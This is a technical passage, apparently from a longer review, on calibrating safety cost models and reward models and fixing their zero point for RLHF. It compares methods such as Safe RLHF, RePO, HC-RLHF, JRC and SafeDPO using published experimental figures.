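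Refitting can also partly correct the probabilities when the ranking and classification terms conflict. In the earlier example of the open gate and the ultrasonic device, equation 6 pulled both probabilities towards 50%, giving 84% and 36% instead of 90% and 30%. Platt scaling with a ≈ 1.3 and b ≈ 0 would correct both. This works across the dataset only if the distortion is similar for other prompts.

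Sharper comparisons cause a distortion that refitting can't undo. The all-night device got a cost of +0.23 although only 45% of raters called it unsafe. In the opposite case, a response that 55% called unsafe got −0.23. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, so it can't give 55% at −0.23 and 45% at +0.23, and would assign 50% to both. The combined loss has put these two responses in the wrong order, and only changing the model or its training could reverse them.

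### Calibrating during training or afterwards

If Platt scaling can supply a zero point, a developer could train on comparisons alone and add the safety labels later. In *MLPlatt*, Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent choice in search ranking, using 200 million searches on Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. For joint training, they tried three weights in the regression-compatible loss that YouTube had adopted. The alternative was to train a ranking model first and then convert its scores into click probabilities.

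The table gives three measures. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed click rates in 20 groups of items, calculated separately for each device type. Order within a search is a standard measure of ranking quality. Order across searches is the chance that a random clicked item scores higher than a random unclicked one, even if they come from different searches.

| Method | Calibration error | Order within a search | Order across searches |
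|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.0376 to 0.0394 | about 0.506 | 0.636 to 0.650 |
| Ranking, then Platt scaling | 0.0277 | 0.508 | 0.567 |
| Ranking, then isotonic regression | 0.0263 | 0.508 | 0.567 |
| Ranking, then MLPlatt | 0.0021 | 0.508 | 0.635 |

Even plain Platt scaling gave better-calibrated probabilities than joint training, and MLPlatt reduced the error by more than a factor of ten. MLPlatt is a small neural network that takes the ranking score and features of the search, such as the query and the device, as input, but no features of the individual item. A penalty during training keeps its output rising with the score. Each search therefore gets its own calibration curve, while the order of items within the search stays the same.

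Most of the improvement came from the facts about the search. When Bajger and colleagues replaced the part of the network that shapes the curve with a single layer, the error was still only 0.0061. That version is close to Platt scaling with a different offset for each search. A single offset for all searches gave an error of 0.0277.

A cost model could use the same design, with a calibrator that reads the prompt but not the response. In Pandit and colleagues' examples, refusals of violent requests scored between 0.79 and 0.99, while harmless answers to harmless questions scored between 0.59 and 0.72. A calibrator could learn to subtract more from the score when the prompt is alarming. It would need safety labels for many kinds of prompt, and it couldn't correct a wrong ranking of responses to the same prompt.

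The jointly trained models were better at ordering items across searches, and Bajger and colleagues didn't try calibrating them afterwards, which might have worked best. The experiment therefore doesn't show that joint training is a mistake. The added flexibility of isotonic regression isn't always an advantage. On data from AliExpress, another shopping site, its calibration error was 0.0709, compared with 0.0056 for Platt scaling and 0.0028 for MLPlatt.

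### Calibrated choices between responses

Recent work on the calibration of reward models mostly concerns choices between responses. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. They used softmax to turn the four scores into probabilities of being best, then compared these probabilities with how often the responses were best.

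Better-calibrated models tended to choose more accurately. The link was strongest in the benchmark's categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in those for mathematics and following precise instructions.

This test can't detect a misplaced zero, because adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A model could pass perfectly while scoring four dangerous responses as acceptable.

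Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated for one kind of prediction and not for another. In one of their examples, all six possible orders of three items are equally common. The model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of two opposite orders and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly gives each item a 50% chance of ranking above any other, but its probability for every full order is wrong by a factor of two. Similarly, calibrated comparisons between responses don't guarantee calibrated safe-or-unsafe predictions for single responses.

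Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing acceptability in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using a language model to judge users' satisfaction from their later messages. For pairs of responses, they fitted Platt scaling to the differences in score on half of a benchmark and measured calibration on the other half. The average error was 2.76 percentage points, against 8.81 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. These are the errors after refitting, and they don't depend on where zero lies.

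A second test used 948 single responses from different conversations, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the user. Peng and colleagues measured how often an accepted response scored higher than a rejected one. Their model did clearly better than reward models trained on comparisons, but its training labels were produced in nearly the same way as the test labels. A single cutoff for all prompts requires scores to be comparable across conversations, as they are measured here, but the test doesn't show where the cutoff should lie.

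User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for safety labels, since people complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected about 572 labels, or about 0.3% of the total. With this correction, the smaller of their two models preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer in 90.4% of test pairs, up from 28.5% without it. But its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

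## Training a policy against the sign

Developers build a cost model so they can train a policy on its scores. A misplaced zero may do harm at that stage, depending on whether the training method uses only the differences between costs or also their signs.

### A limit on the average cost

Dai and colleagues start from a strict goal: the policy should be as helpful as possible, and no response it could write should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every possible response, so they limit the average instead:

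maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here R is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, C is the cost, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. A larger margin d makes the limit on average cost stricter. Dai and colleagues set d to 0 in the first of their three rounds and to 3 in the other two, where the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

A multiplier, λ, balances the two goals. Training favours responses with a high value of (R − λC)/(1 + λ), so a larger λ gives more weight to low cost. The program keeps updating λ as training goes on:

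ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost + d)

Suppose λ is 1, d is 3, and the update speed α is 0.04, as in the last two rounds. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit of −3 by 2, and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92 and training shifts towards helpfulness.

The zero point affects the policy only through this update. Adding 3 to every cost would lower every response's training score by the same amount, so training would still favour the same responses at any given λ. But λ would grow because the average cost would rise by 3. Raising the margin d by 3 has the same effect, so a developer can offset a misplaced zero by changing d. For the same reason, the limit was no longer at the boundary set by the safety labels after the first round.

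If λ is fixed, the zero point has no effect, and a cost model trained only on comparisons would be enough. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 or more and weights of 0.5 or less improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but worse than Safe RLHF.

This is weaker evidence for an adjustable λ than it looks. In theory, training with a fixed weight equal to the value where λ settles would lead to the same best policy, and the seven runs may have missed that value. Both methods also penalise a policy for moving away from the model it started from. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ to keep that penalty in proportion, but the formula for fixed weights has no such division. If the seven runs used the standard penalty, it counted about 50 times less at a weight of 100 than it would have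 in Safe RLHF.

### What an average permits

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, 80 with a cost of −2 and 20 with a cost of +6. The average cost is (−160 + 120)/100 = −0.4. If d is zero, the policy meets the limit even though the cost model scores a fifth of the responses as unsafe.

More generally, if the safe responses have an average cost of −s and the unsafe ones +u, the unsafe share can be as high as (s − d)/(s + u). The table gives this maximum for u = 6.

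| Average cost of safe responses | Same cost as a chance of being unsafe | Largest unsafe share, d = 0 | Largest unsafe share, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 25% | limit out of reach |
| −5 | 0.7% | 45% | 18% |
| −10 | 0.005% | 63% | 44% |

Moving the safe responses from −5 to −10 barely reduces their risk, which was already below 1%, but it lets the unsafe share rise from 45% to 63%. This happens because log-odds have no lower bound, so very safe responses can pull the average down and offset unsafe ones. A developer could instead convert each cost to a probability before averaging, which would give the 100 responses an average of 29%, and then require an average below, say, 5%. An extremely safe response would then count as 0% instead of −10. This requirement limits the real share of unsafe responses only if the probabilities are calibrated.

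The ranking term affects how far below zero the costs of safe responses fall. If raters always label two responses safe and the penalty on squared costs is 0.01, training on the labels alone would bring each cost to about −3.36. Adding the ranking term moves the costs to about −2.51 and −5.45, which lowers their average to −3.98. For two responses that raters always label unsafe, the ranking term raises the average by the same amount.

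At d = 0 these effects cancel, and a mixture of such pairs can be half unsafe whether or not the costs are stretched. At d = 3 they don't cancel, because the costs have stretched and the margin hasn't, so the largest unsafe share rises from about 5% to about 12%. The same margin of 3 can therefore allow different unsafe shares, even when every sign is correct.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation" and give a real example. They trained Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, with Safe RLHF and one of Dai and colleagues' published cost models. The average cost fell to −6.92, but 23% of the responses still had positive costs. The other 77% must therefore have averaged below −9, which, read as log-odds, is a risk of about 1 in 8,000.

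They also started training from a policy whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the limit on the average cost did not make the policy safer. This is expected from the update rule, which lowers λ whenever the average cost is under the limit.

### Penalties on the average and on each response

Pandit and colleagues replace the changing λ with a fixed one and apply it only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. Their objective is E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0), where d now stands for the limit itself. The 100 responses above have an average cost of −0.4, so with a limit of zero they incur no penalty. The method therefore permits the same mixtures as Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it enforces safety only on average, and argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle.

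They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. They used a λ of 20. If rewards can reach 10, the theorem allows an excess of up to 0.5. Their cost model outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so that is half its range. In their experiments, a λ of 30 moved every response to the safe side but made many less helpful, and values between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreak prompts on the unsafe side.

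Their published settings also leave it unclear when the penalty applied. They list the limit as −0.4 or −0.5. A probability always exceeds a negative number, so if the limit is taken literally, the penalty never switched off and the method used a fixed weighting of 20. They may instead have kept Dai and colleagues' convention, in which d is a margin and the limit is −d. The limit would then be 0.4 or 0.5, and a policy could meet it even if 40% or 50% of its responses were certain to be unsafe.

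Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, penalises the average of max(C, 0) instead. Every negative cost counts as zero, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The 100 responses have an average penalty of 20 × 6/100 = 1.2, whether the safe ones have costs of −2 or −20. Within each batch, the program trains on helpfulness alone where the cost is zero or less, and on both helpfulness and cost where the cost is positive. The multiplier can only rise, up to a cap. Because the penalty is still an average, one extreme response doesn't dominate training, so Pandit and colleagues' worry about brittleness applies less to RePO than to a strict limit on the worst response.

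The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues scored the responses with the cost model they had used in training. They also asked GPT-4 which responses to a mostly different set of prompts were safe.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
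| Llama 3.2 | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO's policies also scored higher for helpfulness. Part of the gain may come from a stronger push against harm in general, because RePO also reached lower average costs. Running Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 with a margin of about 12 would show how much the per-response limit adds.

RePO depends on individual signs far more than Safe RLHF does. The all-night ultrasonic device got a cost of +0.23, with 45% of raters calling it unsafe, and its mirror case got −0.23, with 55%. Safe RLHF treats the two almost alike because their costs differ by only 0.46, but RePO penalises the cost of the device and trains the other response purely for helpfulness. Because RePO removes the slack that comes from averaging costs, errors near zero do more harm.

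### A statistical test after training

A policy can also meet a limit by luck on the prompts used in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. During training, they limit the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation. They then test the policy on held-out prompts (4,000 in the main experiments) and use the resulting costs to calculate an upper bound that should lie above the true average cost 90% of the time. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no policy.

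The costs of the 100 responses have a standard deviation of 3.2. The table shows how each method would treat a policy with that mixture of responses when the limit is zero. For HC-RLHF's training stage, the multiple is about 0.5, assuming a batch of 128 responses.

| Method | Quantity under the limit or penalty | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | average cost | −0.4 | λ falls |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | positive part of the average | 0 | no penalty |
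| RePO | average of the positive parts | 1.2 | penalty |
| HC-RLHF, training | average + 0.5 standard deviations | 1.2 | λ rises |
| HC-RLHF, test on 4,000 prompts | average + 0.02 standard deviations | −0.34 | passes |

The training stage discourages this mixture because its costs vary so much, but the mixture passes the final test. It would pass a larger test with more confidence, because more data makes the average cost more certain, and that average can be low enough to pass even when some costs are positive. The same statistics could bound the share of positive costs, which would give about 21% for this policy. With raters' labels in place of costs, they would bound the share of responses that people call unsafe.

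A deeper problem with the guarantee is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone. They leave out the classification terms, which they say artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. But those terms also tie zero to the safety labels, so without them the test shows only that the average cost is below an arbitrary number.

If they kept Dai and colleagues' penalty on squared costs, the number isn't completely arbitrary, but it is no better as a safety boundary. The penalty alone would set the constant for each prompt, and the penalty is smallest when the prompt's costs average zero. A fully flexible model would therefore give each prompt's training responses an average cost of zero, whether they were all harmless or all dangerous.

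In 30 trials with a limit of zero, every policy passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the most the method allows, 30 trials without a failure would happen only 4% of the time. This result supports the guarantee, but no trial produced a policy that needed to be rejected. In single runs with stricter limits, HC-RLHF met all of them down to −12, while Safe RLHF met −7 and missed −9.

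OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compared responses from the two methods' Llama 3.2 policies on 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties, which is about the smallest difference that would be statistically significant. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30. Both policies used the same unanchored cost model, so these gains show that the cost model ranked responses usefully, which doesn't require a meaningful zero.

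### Llama 2's threshold of 0.15

When Meta trained Llama 2, it used the score from one of two reward models for each response, rather than an average. The safety model's scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. A response received its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score.

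A score of 0.15 corresponds to a cost of +1.73 in Safe RLHF's terms, or an 85% chance of being unsafe. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below this threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold caught 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). At the scale's midpoint of 0.5, Meta's reward model with the safety loss had caught about 90%.

The choice of 0.15 doesn't show that the midpoint was in the wrong place. Responses below the threshold have predicted risks between 85% and 100%, and the observed rate of 89% is within that range, as calibration requires. This is a weak check, because if most of these scores were close to zero, a calibrated model would have had an observed rate of nearly 100%.

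A better reason to avoid the midpoint is that it could produce too many false alarms on ordinary prompts. Suppose half of the test responses were unsafe. The two figures then imply that the rule flagged about 7% of the safe ones. If only 2% of the responses to untagged prompts are unsafe and the same error rates hold, 14% of the flagged responses would be unsafe. A threshold of 0.5 would flag even more safe responses. Even with perfect calibration, the midpoint only marks where the two labels are equally likely, so a developer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each unsafe response caught.

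After choosing a score, Meta's developers converted it back to log-odds and "whitened" it, which normally means subtracting the average and rescaling the spread. The position of zero in the safety score then no longer matters, so the absolute judgment of safe or unsafe affects training only through the threshold.

### How safe the policies became

Over the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. On the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, human judges put the final policy 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness.

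Dai and colleagues also changed the prompts, labels, cost model and limit along the way, so the fall to 2.45% reflects the whole procedure, and no comparison shows how much the position of zero contributed.

The policy was also much less safe on other people's prompts. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, human evaluators called 64.0% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses safe on a set of prompts that the researchers had written partly to provoke failures, and 57.0% on JailbreakBench, a public set designed to get around safety training. An average cost below the limit on one set of prompts is weak evidence that it will be below the limit on another. Chittepu and colleagues likewise restrict their guarantee to prompts like those in the test.

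### Labels alone as the cost

Dai and colleagues tested whether the comparisons matter by training a policy with the raw output of a safety classifier as its cost. They report that this improved harmlessness much less than the combined cost model did. Their evidence is a single point on a chart of GPT-4's verdicts, and they don't describe the classifier's training in detail.

A ranking term plausibly helps train a policy by giving the less harmful of two unsafe responses a lower cost. If raters always label both responses unsafe, training on the labels alone gives both the same cost, about +3.36 with the penalty on squared costs, so a policy gains nothing by moving from the worse response to the less harmful one. With the ranking term, the same move lowers the cost from 5.45 to 2.51. This matters most on prompts where the policy rarely writes a safe response.

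Pandit and colleagues got the opposite result. Their cost model learns from labels alone, and human judges preferred their policy to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness on 677 of 1,172 prompts, with 455 losses and 40 ties. The win rate is 0.59 if a tie counts as half a win. The two policies differed in both the cost model and the penalty, so they also trained policies with each combination of the two. The table shows the share of responses that human evaluators called safe.

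| Cost model | Training objective | Their own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' | changing λ | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Dai and colleagues' | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues' | changing λ | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues' | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The new cost model helped under both objectives, by 11 to 24 percentage points. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, gave a similar pattern on JailbreakBench. The gains from the cost model are therefore not just a side effect of the penalty. The gain from the fixed penalty fits poorly with Dai and colleagues' result for fixed weights, especially if the penalty never switched off.

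The table still doesn't isolate the effect of dropping comparisons, because Pandit and colleagues' cost model also differs in its starting network and training data. Its outputs are also probabilities, so a very safe response can only slightly offset an unsafe one. Applying σ to the costs from Dai and colleagues' model would limit the offset in the same way without dropping comparisons.

The two results show that people can find a policy safer than Safe RLHF's even if it was trained without comparisons, and that a classifier isn't always a good substitute for the combined cost model. They don't show whether the ranking term helps when everything else is equal. To test that, researchers could train the same network on the same responses with and without the term, convert both outputs to probabilities, and use each to train a policy under the same objective. They would also need human safety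 labels for the resulting policies, because the two cost models might disagree about which policy is safer.

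## Other ways to give the score a zero point

Equation 6 uses two judgments from raters, a comparison and a safety label, and fits both with a single number. Other designs change the question raters answer, give the model more than one output, or omit the cost model. Most of them come from outside safety research. In the reward models below, a higher score means a better response, the reverse of a cost.

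### Letting raters reject everything

Rho and Lee add one choice to each comparison. A rater may pick one of the responses or reject them all, which economists call taking the outside option. For a set of J responses with scores R₁ to R_J, their model is

P(rater picks response i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

P(rater rejects all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

This is the multinomial logit formula. The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), because the outside option has a score of zero. Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm leaves R_i, so a response's score is the log-odds of picking it over rejecting everything. If a rater sees only one response, the chance that they accept it is σ(R), and a score of zero means half of raters would accept it.

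Suppose 70% of raters would accept the ultrasonic device and 10% would accept opening the gate, if they saw each answer alone. The scores are then 0.85 and −2.20, which are the earlier calibrated costs with their signs reversed. If raters see both answers together, the model predicts that 68% will pick the device, 3% will pick the gate and 29% will reject both.

Within one such set, evidence about order can't conflict with evidence about acceptability, because two scores can reproduce any three shares that add up to 100%. They can conflict under equation 6, where two scores have to fit three separate shares.

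The design avoids this conflict by collecting less information. A rater who picks the device doesn't reveal whether opening the gate is also acceptable. A rater who rejects both the gate and the poison doesn't reveal which is worse, so the model has to infer their order from how often raters reject each. A policy that writes only unsafe responses gets a weaker signal about how to improve.

The formula also assumes that a rater's random errors on different responses are independent. This fails when responses are similar. Suppose a set contains three near-copies of the ultrasonic device answer. The 30% of raters who object to the device reject the set, and the other 70% split evenly among the copies, so each copy gets 23.3%. Each copy therefore scores ln(0.233/0.30) = −0.25, which marks it as unacceptable even though 70% of raters accept the answer. Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable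 approximation for their setting and say that correlated responses would need a richer model. Refusals from a single policy are often near-copies, so the problem could be common in safety data.

In their 2025 experiment, a small language model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the raters. A continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier gave it more than a 50% chance of being positive. To simulate each choice, Rho and Lee added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded which was highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

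Rho and Lee then used the model for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. With this method, false acceptances (unacceptable responses that score above zero) doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. If 95% of single responses to a hard prompt score below zero, the best of 32 stays below zero only 19% of the time. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as N grows, so that the best of N falls below it as often as a single response falls below zero. The thresholds were 0.60 for 16 responses and 0.75 for 32.

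The table compares three procedures with a budget of 32 responses. The two-batch versions stop after the first 16 if the best of those exceeds the threshold. Recall is the share of acceptable responses that the procedure accepted.

| Procedure | Threshold | False acceptances | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 0 | 210 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16 | 0 | 225 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16 | 0.60, then 0.75 | 63 | 65.7% |

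False acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63, but only because of the higher thresholds, which also rejected about a third of the acceptable responses. With the threshold at zero, the two-batch version made slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32. All three procedures used the same reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that an outside option works better than safety labels, or even better than comparisons alone.

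The experiment also differs greatly from a safety judgment. The simulated raters followed the exact formula that the model fits, but real raters may not. The outside option had the same score for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test standards that vary by prompt. Real raters might also reject a set because it is useless rather than dangerous, unless their guidelines restrict rejection to harm.

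### Treating the winner as good and the loser as bad

A cheaper approach is to infer the labels from the comparisons. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, did this for the reward model of Eurus, a family of language models for mathematics, coding and logic. With r_c for the score of the chosen response and r_r for the rejected one, the loss is

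−log σ(r_c − r_r) − log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r)

This is equation 6 with every pair treated as a mixed pair.

The inferred labels are correct for Yuan and colleagues' reasoning data because each pair contains one solution that reaches the known answer and one that doesn't. They use the two extra terms only for these pairs and train on general conversations with the ranking term alone. They argue that preferences in conversation are relative, because many answers to the same question can be valid, whereas a reasoning problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones.

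They tested the terms on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response should get the higher score. The table gives the percentage of pairs scored in the right order.

| Loss | Reasoning | Difficult chat | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and inferred labels | 87.0 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Ranking only | 77.5 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| Inferred labels only | 84.2 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 80.8 |

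The inferred labels improved the ordering of reasoning answers by 9.5 percentage points. Part of this gain could come from the greater weight that the extra terms give each reasoning pair relative to the conversation data. The benchmark tests only order, so it can't show whether zero separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Even with perfect labels, the zero point depends on the base rate, as it does for a cost model. Half of the solutions in these pairs are correct, so a score of zero means even odds of being correct only when half of the solutions being scored are correct.

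The inference fails for harm comparisons. Talking to the neighbour and using the ultrasonic device are both safe, but the neighbour wins that comparison, so the loss would label the device bad. Over all six pairs of answers about the dog, the neighbour wins three comparisons, the device two, the gate one and the poison none. These counts place zero between the device and the gate, which happens to be correct, but they would be the same if all four answers were safe or all four were dangerous.

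Inferred labels would be wrong for one response in every pair where both responses are safe or both are unsafe. In the first round of Safe RLHF, that would make 42% of all labels wrong.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

Ratings on a numerical scale also give scores an absolute level. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) combined such ratings with comparisons. Raters graded each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They also compared two responses to each prompt and said whether the better one was slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3).

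Training had two stages. The first fitted the scores to the ratings by minimising the squared difference between them. The second continued from that model and trained on the comparisons with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

−m · log σ(r_c − r_r)

A strong preference therefore counts three times as much as a slight one. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
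| Ratings only | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Comparisons only | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 | 91.5 |

The best order scored 0.7 points higher overall than ratings alone but did no better on safety. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so differences this small may partly reflect that choice.

The comparisons contain information that the ratings lack. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Replacing the real comparisons with ones derived from the ratings removed the gain and gave an overall accuracy of 92.9.

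After the first stage, most scores lie between 0 ("not helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful"). Zero is the bottom of this scale, so it doesn't separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, but a developer can choose a boundary, such as 3 ("mostly helpful"). Wang and colleagues call these scores well calibrated, meaning only that the scores still correspond to points on the rating scale.

The second stage didn't preserve the scale. The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Such drift would be expected from a loss that depends only on score differences. Some of it may come from a further step, in which Wang and colleagues extrapolated the second stage's weight changes by a factor of 1.52. They recommend rating-based models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and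 comparison-based ones only for choosing among responses to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues' ratings couldn't have provided a safety boundary, since the dataset excludes unsafe content. Raters did have a form of outside option, as they could answer "neither response is valid", for instance when both responses gave the wrong time in Singapore. Wang and colleagues discarded these votes, which could have helped locate the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

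To stop the scale from drifting, a developer can keep the rating loss active throughout training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, did so with a network that has two sets of outputs. (This is not the team that studied video search at Kuaishou.) One output is a score s for comparisons. The others, m, predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss adds a term for each:

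−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + ‖m(response) − ratings‖²

The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts, because the outputs share only the underlying network. Zhang and colleagues found that training on each task improved performance on the other. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, adding the rating task raised the comparison score's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the comparison task raised the accuracy of the averaged ratings from 66.0 to 79.9.

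The two sets of outputs have different zero points because the squared error ties the predicted ratings to the raters' scale throughout training, while the comparison score still has an arbitrary constant. Zhang and colleagues also try averaging both into one number, but the result again contains the arbitrary constant. They prove that, for some constants c and ε, a response with comparison score s has an average predicted rating of at least c·s − ε. A high comparison score therefore guarantees a minimum average predicted rating, but the guarantee is useful only if ε is small.

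### Separate outputs for order and probability

A model can also compute one probability from two outputs. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduces JRC, a method of this kind developed for advertising at Alibaba. The model gives each advertisement a "click" output u and a "no click" output v, and the predicted chance of a click is σ(u − v).

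JRC trains this probability with the ordinary logistic loss. Its ranking loss compares the advertisements that a user saw in the same session:

- for a clicked advertisement i, −log[exp(u_i) / sum of exp(u_j)]
- for an unclicked advertisement i, −log[exp(v_i) / sum of exp(v_j)]

Adding the same amount to u and v for one advertisement leaves its click probability unchanged but moves the advertisement relative to the others in the ranking loss. With a single output, any change that improves the ranking also changes the probability. Sheng and colleagues argue that one number can't represent both the chance of a click and the chance of coming first in a list.

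The same idea would resolve the conflict over the two ultrasonic devices, which 30% and 45% of raters call unsafe although 95% find the all-night one worse. Suppose a cost model uses u for comparisons and u − v for safety labels:

| | u | v | u − v | Predicted chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark-triggered device | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 30% |
| All-night device | 2.94 | 3.14 | −0.20 | 45% |

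The difference in u is 2.94, and σ(2.94) is 95%, so the model reproduces all three shares. Equation 6 gave 19%, 56% and 84% instead.

The disadvantage is that the comparison output u has no boundary between safe and unsafe, while u − v doesn't reflect how decisively raters prefer one device. The two can also order a pair of responses differently, with one response having the higher u and the other the higher chance of being unsafe. Comparisons may also do less to improve the safety probabilities when labels are scarce, although training each output can still improve the other through the shared network, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

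Safe RLHF could use the comparison output as the cost in the policy's training score, where only differences between responses matter. It could use the probability from u − v to update the multiplier λ, since that update depends on the absolute level. The limit would then apply to the average probability and would no longer depend on how much the comparisons spread out the costs.

JRC's final prediction is still the single number u − v. The table gives results from Alibaba's own data, with 1.8 billion training examples. Ranking accuracy is how often a clicked advertisement scored above an unclicked one for the same user.

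| Training | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.6642 | 0.0021 |
| Pairwise ranking only | 0.6710 | 0.4517 |
| Both, with one output | 0.6673 | 0.0024 |
| JRC, with two outputs | 0.6705 | 0.0018 |

JRC ranked nearly as well as the pairwise model and had the lowest calibration error. In a live test it raised the click rate by 4.4%, and Alibaba adopted it in May 2022. The extra output may not explain the whole improvement over the one-output combination, because Sheng and colleagues also changed the ranking loss. Their loss learns from sessions without clicks, which produce no pairs for the usual pairwise loss.

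Comparing advertisements across a whole training batch instead of within a session raised the calibration error to 0.0029 and eliminated most of the ranking gain. On Avazu, a public advertising dataset, training on labels alone gave better-calibrated predictions than JRC, with an error of 0.0042 against 0.0065.

### Reordering pairs instead of scoring them

The last design has no cost model and therefore no cost whose zero needs fixing. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the score of a response y:

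score(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the model before training, and β is a constant. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores. A response scores zero when training has left its probability unchanged, whether or not the response is safe.

SafeDPO needs helpfulness comparisons and a safety label for each response, but no harm comparisons. Before training, it swaps any pair in which the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, so that the safe response counts as the winner. It leaves all other pairs unchanged.

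Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the strict goal of being as helpful as possible without ever writing an unsafe response. Dai and colleagues replaced that goal with a limit on average harm. Kim and colleagues keep it by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so a safe response beats an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is.

The derivation doesn't cover pairs with two unsafe responses, because the difference between two infinite penalties is undefined. The 2025 version keeps the helpfulness order for these pairs, so if both responses explain how to make methamphetamine, training favours the more useful recipe. Such pairs made up 44% of the harm data in the first round of Safe RLHF. Another 41% had two safe responses, so on that data the safety labels would affect training only through the remaining 15%.

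Kim and colleagues add a margin, Δ, to strengthen the signal from mixed pairs, and report a proof that it doesn't change the best policy. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, describes the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the original objective. Both can be true, because a margin that doesn't change the best policy can still change the policy that training reaches in practice.

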